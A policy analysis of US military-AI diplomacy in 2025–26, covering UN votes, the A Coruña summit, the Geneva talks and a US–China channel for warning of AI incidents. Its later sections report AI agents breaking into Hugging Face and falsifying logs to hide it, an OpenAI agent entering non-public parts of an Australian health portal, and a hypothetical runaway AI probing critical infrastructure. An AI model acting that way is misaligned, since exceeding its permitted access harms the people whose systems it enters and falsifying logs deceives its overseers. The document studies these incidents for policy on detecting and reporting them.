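The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the resolution on military AI, whose main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate told the committee that governments would proceed step by step and that the sponsors had no fixed endpoint in mind, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record.

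The American delegation saw the talks as the first step toward a global system of control over AI and over American forces. In its *Explanation of vote*, the delegation promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and said that settling AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The talks were a three-day meeting with no power to decide anything, so the objection was to where they might lead. The delegation said it welcomed discussions outside the UN and called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. It did not mention the Declaration, the most obvious example of American work on the subject outside the UN.

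Russia also voted against the resolution, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate called the text an attempt to promote an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use", a phrase the United States had helped spread through the Declaration. Iran, which abstained, found the same phrase ambiguous and restrictive.

The resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged the expert group in Geneva to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States does not seem to have explained its vote against the resolution. On October 23, its delegation had called the Geneva group the best forum for the subject and urged more governments to endorse the draft articles that the United States and its allies had proposed in 2023 (*Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). In SIPRI's review of 2025, Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration, rising international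 tensions and objections to the text probably contributed to the American shift.

Britain and France joined the United States in voting against the third resolution, in which the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore. In a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three countries that voted against objected that the text paid too little attention to AI's possible benefits, and they repeated their commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

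That promise covers less than the resolution, because it applies only to actions critical to a decision, and the governments themselves judge which actions those are. The resolution covers the whole system, including software that sorts routine data. The head of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's data analysis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The three governments therefore had a practical reason to prefer their own wording.

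The Trump administration also objects to UN texts that mention gender or the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of social and economic targets, but that does not explain these votes. Another US *Explanation of vote* lists 16 resolutions with such language and does not include these three.

### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit, postponed from the previous September, in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The first endorsers included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 endorsers but still did not include the United States, China,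 Russia, India or Israel.

Press reports counted 20 principles, but the text REAIM (2026) published has 21 numbered recommendations. Many repeat the Declaration's ten measures, such as legal reviews, training, and testing for defined uses. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | The Declaration (2023) | A Coruña (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Take "appropriate care"; train people to make informed judgments | Software that advises on decisions should support human judgment and not replace it |
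| Risk assessment | No separate provision | Consider assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment |
| Records | Methods and data that defense staff can audit | Audit trails, incident reports and lessons learned |
| Responsibility | Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Clear chains of command, and a national official to coordinate responsible use |
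| Tampering with data | No separate provision | Protect data from theft and deliberate corruption |
| Other governments | Release "appropriate information" and keep meeting | Share methods for legal review and risk assessment; consider visits and crisis communication |
| Very advanced AI | No mention | Expect that AGI or superintelligence could outpace methods of testing |
| Shutting systems down | One example of a safeguard | No mention |

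The A Coruña document is closer to a confidence-building measure than the Declaration is, because its additions on incidents, visits and crisis communication would give other governments something to see or a way to ask questions. Its reference to superintelligence is also new for a text addressed to armed forces.

But the drafters qualified nearly everything that might constrain a government, and the Pentagon could have endorsed the whole text without giving up any weapons. States would exchange information voluntarily and "where consistent with national security", and they would only "consider" risk assessments and crisis communication. The text omits nuclear weapons, which the Seoul blueprint had covered.

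The United States does not seem to have published a reason for refusing to sign, and press accounts do not name the head of its delegation. Waldersee, in *EEUU y China se marginan de una declaración conjunta*, reported for Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both explanations concerned the low turnout in general, and neither came from an American official.

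### Geneva in 2026

The talks on military AI that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva in June 2026. India's ambassador warned of a "real risk of fragmentation" as separate groups of countries wrote competing rules, according to NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"*. He acknowledged that governments still disagreed about which forum should set the rules. Press coverage does not seem to record an American position at the meeting. The UN's disarmament office was to summarize the discussion for the General Assembly that autumn.

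The United States was much more active in the expert group on autonomous weapons, which had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. At its last session, in early September, American and Russian officials spent about 15 hours proposing changes, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in UNIAN's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ*. The Post relied on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

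The group cut a requirement that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably, and a provision for a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch, which followed the negotiations, said explainability and traceability were also cut, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The final text still recognized that armies need human control and judgment to comply with the law of war. That was a concession by Washington, which had argued in 2025 that control and judgment were useful guidance but not legal requirements.

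Reliability and traceability are among the Pentagon's ethical principles, which the American delegation had cited in New York as proof of its leadership. The delegation may have feared that other governments would use the same words in an international text as a standard for judging American weapons. The provision on checking targets could also have slowed American operations. The Post reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. That is about one every 90 seconds, although a large staff could divide the checking.

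The parties to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons then met on November 16–20 to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement. The United States proposed that the expert group work for five more years on a non-binding instrument. *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek, describes a paper in which the United States repeated its earlier arguments that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that autonomy can protect civilians. The United States also argued that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate. It said it preferred non-binding rules because governments can update them faster as technology changes and because they avoid creating separate rules for the countries that ratify a treaty.

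The argument about speed is reasonable in general, but less so for a plan that would take five years. The argument about separate rules applies to every treaty, including those banning chemical and biological weapons.

IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, reported that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Russia held up the first day by blocking the agenda. Later that month, Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* referred to a "recent setback" in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty.

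### Why Washington refused

Tension with Europe is the weakest explanation for the American decisions. The United States issued its joint statement on nuclear weapons with Britain and France three months before A Coruña, so it could still work with European governments on military AI when their interests matched. The tension may better explain other countries' caution. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection, were not among the 45 endorsers in July. But a few months earlier all four had co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI that Washington opposed, so fear of offending the Americans had not stopped them then.

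Distrust of international forums explains more of the US refusal to sign than concern for American forces does. A week after A Coruña, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, according to AP (2026). The panel does not cover military uses, so concern for American forces cannot explain that vote. In 2025 the United States was also one of only three countries to oppose a resolution on confidence-building measures in space. At the close of that session, an American delegate said his country had negotiated "only where we saw opportunities to advance US priorities", according to the United Nations.

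REAIM is not a UN body, however, and the Americans had just said they welcomed talks outside the UN. They may have thought REAIM and the UN were too closely connected. The A Coruña text takes note of the resolution they had opposed, and Spain's representative asked in his closing speech for the summit's conclusions to enter UN debates, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La cumbre internacional Reaim pide a la ONU que incorpore sus conclusiones* (2026). The administration did not avoid every multilateral text, and four months later it collected 35 signatures on its own declaration on AI opportunity. It most resisted language that other governments could adopt without its consent. In Geneva, which it called the best forum, the consensus rule let it block any wording it disliked.

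The content mattered too, especially because the Pentagon's policy was changing. A January 2026 Pentagon memo prioritized faster adoption of AI to achieve "Military AI Dominance". The memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). That requirement was part of Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered officials to update in June. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, so the requirement may still have been in force.

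Three weeks after the summit, the Pentagon also rejected Anthropic's conditions on the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Having refused such limits from a contractor, it had little reason to welcome even mild recommendations from 35 governments.

The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will restrain themselves more than their rivals will. That would be a good explanation for refusing a ban, but it fits the A Coruña text poorly because reporting incidents and assessing risks would not have put American forces behind China's.

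The UN votes therefore probably reflect a presidential policy against international rules on AI. At A Coruña, that policy and the Pentagon's push for speed were both reasons not to sign, and without a published explanation it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

### Whether State argued for signing

There is no public evidence that anyone at the State Department argued for endorsing the A Coruña document or for repeating the American yes votes of 2024. If officials in ACN or ET did so, the record would be in internal memoranda. The American explanation of its vote on military AI begins with what "the Trump Administration has made clear", which suggests that the diplomats were applying a policy set above them.

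This period therefore fails the first test, since the offices did not publicly seek any new limit on American military AI. They also had no open dispute with the Pentagon. The one exception on the third test is the joint statement of October 2025, which renewed the American promise of human control of nuclear weapons in almost the same words that the drafters had cut from the Declaration in 2023. The new administration could easily have left the promise out, but the Pentagon had already accepted it in 2022, under Biden, which probably helped it survive. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had invited China and Russia to make the same promise, as Britain and France had done, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

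## September–November 2026: the US–China channel for AI incidents

While American diplomats resisted binding rules on military AI in New York and Geneva, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel is a confidence-building measure, like the message center the State Department has run since 1988, but the Treasury Department negotiated this one. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was operating, which incidents it would cover, or who would answer it.

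### From a hotline proposal to the September agreement

The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions did not create a way to talk if an AI system went wrong. Christian Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had proposed one that June. Ruhl, whose article drew on research by the philanthropic group Founders Pledge, argued that efforts to prevent AI accidents will sometimes fail, so governments also need a way to contain them. He gave two examples:

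- An American military drone malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington wants to tell the Chinese armed forces that whatever the drone is doing is unintended.
- An AI system built by a company in a third country starts gathering resources on the world's stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China finds out and needs American help within minutes.

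The two armed forces could deal with the drone themselves, since one of them owns it. Handling the runaway system would take officials who can judge what a company's AI is doing and make the company stop it. The 2026 incidents were closer to the runaway system, except that the company was American. According to the US government broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

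Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. By early September, the United States also wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

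On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, the subject the two governments were least likely to agree on.

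Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington later that week, along with a regular dialogue on AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### What each government reported

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the written accounts of the September agreement, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The accounts of what followed differ more.

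| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Topics for November | Testing models before release, human judgment, incident alerts | Risks and benefits, without a list of topics |
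| Shenzhen, November 19 | People involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference in names could cause trouble if officials had to decide whether a break-in by a small, ordinary AI model was a "super intelligence incident", but it probably matters little otherwise.

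In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the new dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Bessent added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

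Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

1. People should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
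3. Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person's involvement.

Taken literally, the first version would cover even a ship's automatic defenses against missiles. The third would let software choose every target once a person had ordered the operation to begin. Few governments would object to a rule that weak, because none is known to want software to decide when to start a war.

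The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning armed forces. Xi may have made a military commitment in private, or Bessent may have interpreted a general remark as one.

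Trump's comments did not settle the question. On the day of the meeting, he said that he and Xi thought at least minimal safeguards were a good idea but had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). On November 20 he announced "joint guardrails". Eight days later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Biden–Xi statement covered far fewer decisions but was clear about which decision it meant.

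### Who runs the channel

Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November 16 export control rule, which made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September discussions as part of economic and trade consultations.

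So far, the channel may consist mostly of the two men. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, people familiar with the discussions said the alert mechanism was not yet operating and senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly (Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*). They did not explain the delay. Public statements did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

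The State Department has no publicly announced role in the US–China channel. Its lead role in arms control negotiations may not cover a channel that limits no weapons, and the president can choose his own negotiator. ET or ACN could reasonably claim responsibility for the subject, and officials from either bureau may have advised Bessent without a public announcement.

State's public work in November concerned competition with China. On November 15 it announced the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokesperson responded by criticizing what VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings". On November 30 State and two other agencies warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier.

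Having Treasury lead the channel helps because Bessent can get a decision from the president faster than an assistant secretary in ACN can, and He Lifeng already knows him. But a channel that depends on two people may not work when one of them is asleep or has left office. The channel is also close to the trade negotiations, in which each government looks for ways to pressure the other.

We can learn little about the arms control offices from the three tests here. The military understanding would bind American forces if it had a definite meaning, but Bessent announced it and nobody at State has publicly claimed credit. No Pentagon objection has become public. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026). The third version of the understanding would not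 block that command. Neither agreement has yet been through a change of president.

### The nuclear message center as a model

The message center's link with Moscow offers a tested design, but it was built for weapons that governments own and events that they plan.

| Feature | Link with Moscow | AI channel, as announced | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed events, such as a missile launch | "Serious" incidents | Incidents are accidents or attacks, and new kinds keep appearing |
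| Threshold | Every listed event counts | No published definition | Nobody may know the harm at first |
| Format | Agreed wording for each type of notice | None published | The cause may be uncertain |
| Deadline | Set for each event, often before it happens | Swift notice, with no fixed time | The clock can start only when someone notices |
| Operator | Watch officers at State and the Russian Defense Ministry | Not named | Someone has to understand the technical evidence |
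| Domestic reporting duty | The armed forces draft notices about their own weapons | No announced duty | Companies hold the evidence |
| Confidentiality | Messages are secret unless both sides agree otherwise | No published rule | A notice can reveal what a model can do |

Experts interviewed by VOA differed on what kind of incident would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

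Triolo's test is closer to the nuclear model. Investigators can often establish that an agent entered a system without permission long before they know how much damage it did. Chan's test would produce fewer messages, so two suspicious governments might accept it more easily. But it requires the government that caused the problem to estimate the harm to the other, which it has an obvious reason to understate. The two governments could combine these approaches by requiring notice of unauthorized access to a short list of systems, such as hospitals and power grids, and leaving other messages to each side's judgment, as the 1987 agreement does.

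Unlike a missile notice, an AI notice often could not be complete when sent, so the first message would need to be short, stating when the activity began, which systems it reached, whether it has stopped, whether the sender's government ordered it, and whom to contact. The cause could follow later. The sender should also separate what the logs record from what investigators have confirmed, because agents that falsify logs, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, can mislead their own developers.

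Advance notice makes a missile test less alarming, but nobody can give notice of an accident before it happens. Companies could announce risky AI tests, but this would reveal their research schedules and would not help if they thought a test was safe. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel might therefore need a reporting deadline of minutes for such incidents and of days for others.

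**Operator.** Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assess an incident. State's message center could then translate and send a notice about it, once the center had a link with Beijing and enough staff who read Mandarin.

Which office handles the channel on the Chinese side matters as much as which one handles it on the American side. Notices to Moscow go directly to the Russian military, but if a notice about an AI agent in a Chinese power grid went to He Lifeng's economic officials, they would have to pass it to the people protecting the grid. Norway's notice to Russia about a 1995 rocket launch was lost while being passed on in a similar way.

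The largest gap is the lack of a domestic duty to report incidents. The Pentagon knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may not know that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign computer. Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Washington has so far relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies. On December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". These steps could help companies discover incidents sooner, but none of the milestones CNA lists requires them to report what they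 discover to the government.

**Confidentiality.** Russia learns little about how to build a missile from a notice that one has left its factory, but China may learn from a notice about a break-in that an American model can defeat a certain kind of security. Describing the weakness could also help others exploit it before the victim repairs it, and the timing of the notice shows how quickly the sender detects such incidents.

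The government could identify the affected computers, which is what the victim needs to know first, without revealing the model's name or method. Chan suggested that cooperation might start with exchanges of technical information that omit sensitive details. Companies also need to know what will happen to their reports, because they would have a strong reason to define "incident" narrowly if their secrets could reach a Chinese competitor through the channel.

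### The Australian case: 84 days

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. The agent had entered non-public parts of the portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

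The US–China channel would not have covered this incident, because Australia is not a party to it. But the case shows which rules would speed up a warning. The delay consists of the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell someone. EconoTimes does not report when OpenAI noticed, so the table works through two assumptions about the date. The table also assumes that the US government knew nothing before the Australian government did, and it counts June 18 as day 0.

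| Rules in force | Warning arrives if OpenAI noticed on day 5 | Warning arrives if OpenAI noticed on day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in June | Day 84 | Day 84 |
| Washington must pass on a warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident | Day 84 | Day 84 |
| The same, and companies must tell Washington within 72 hours of noticing | Day 9 | Day 84 |
| Both, and companies must check their agents' outside connections every week | Day 9 | Day 11 |

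A deadline that applied only to governments would not speed up the warning, because the US government would not yet know about the breach. Requiring the company to report would save 75 days, but only if it had noticed the breach early. If it had noticed late, only the weekly check would help, and only if it caught the breach. A country that wanted quick warnings from the United States would therefore gain more from rules for American companies than from a better hotline.

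Whether Washington would have had to send a warning also depends on the threshold. If OpenAI's account is right, the breach caused no serious physical or economic harm and probably did not threaten national security. Washington would then have had to send a warning under Triolo's test, but might not have had to under Chan's or the one Bessent proposed in September.

If the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion in the second week and traced it to American servers. They would have had no American explanation for the next ten weeks, and might have concluded that an intelligence agency was responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on November 15, writing that it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The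 Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### Unanswered calls and misuse

Skeptics can point to times when China cut off contact in a crisis. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended talks under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defense ministers after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

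One reply is that a duty officer can receive, acknowledge and pass on a written notice even while the leaders refuse to speak. The message center's link with Moscow has worked this way throughout the war in Ukraine. The maritime talks between the United States and China also recovered. The two sides have met twice a year since 2024, and officers from both countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit.

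This answers only part of the objection. Beijing evidently thought suspending military talks was a useful way to punish Washington, and it could think the same about suspending an AI channel, especially one attached to trade negotiations. Triolo expected the channel to remain useful in tense periods only if it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

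The channel has survived some strain, though it may not yet have carried a message. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule of November 16, yet Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety three days later. Trump and Xi were still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December despite new disputes, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI early that month.

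Governments could also misuse the channel. An intelligence agency might break into a power grid and, once discovered, have its government blame a runaway AI agent. The best protection is to judge a notice by when it arrives. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim finds it gives up secrecy, which a spy would rarely do. An explanation that arrives 84 days later, or only after the victim complains, deserves much less trust. The victim can also compare the notice with its own records. These checks make deception harder but don't rule it out, because an early, accurate message could still hide a second operation.

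Officials might use questions about an incident to learn about the other side's models. The former officials who valued the AI talks for insight into Chinese weaknesses have given Beijing a reason to suspect this. A fixed list of facts to share would limit this, since neither side would have to answer questions beyond it.

Accusations could also crowd out warnings. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said any AI-based attack "you see" came from Chinese models. If he meant deliberate attacks by criminals or governments, he may have had evidence he did not present. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal ran on American models. If Washington asks for explanations only when it suspects a Chinese model, Chinese officials will have little reason to answer.
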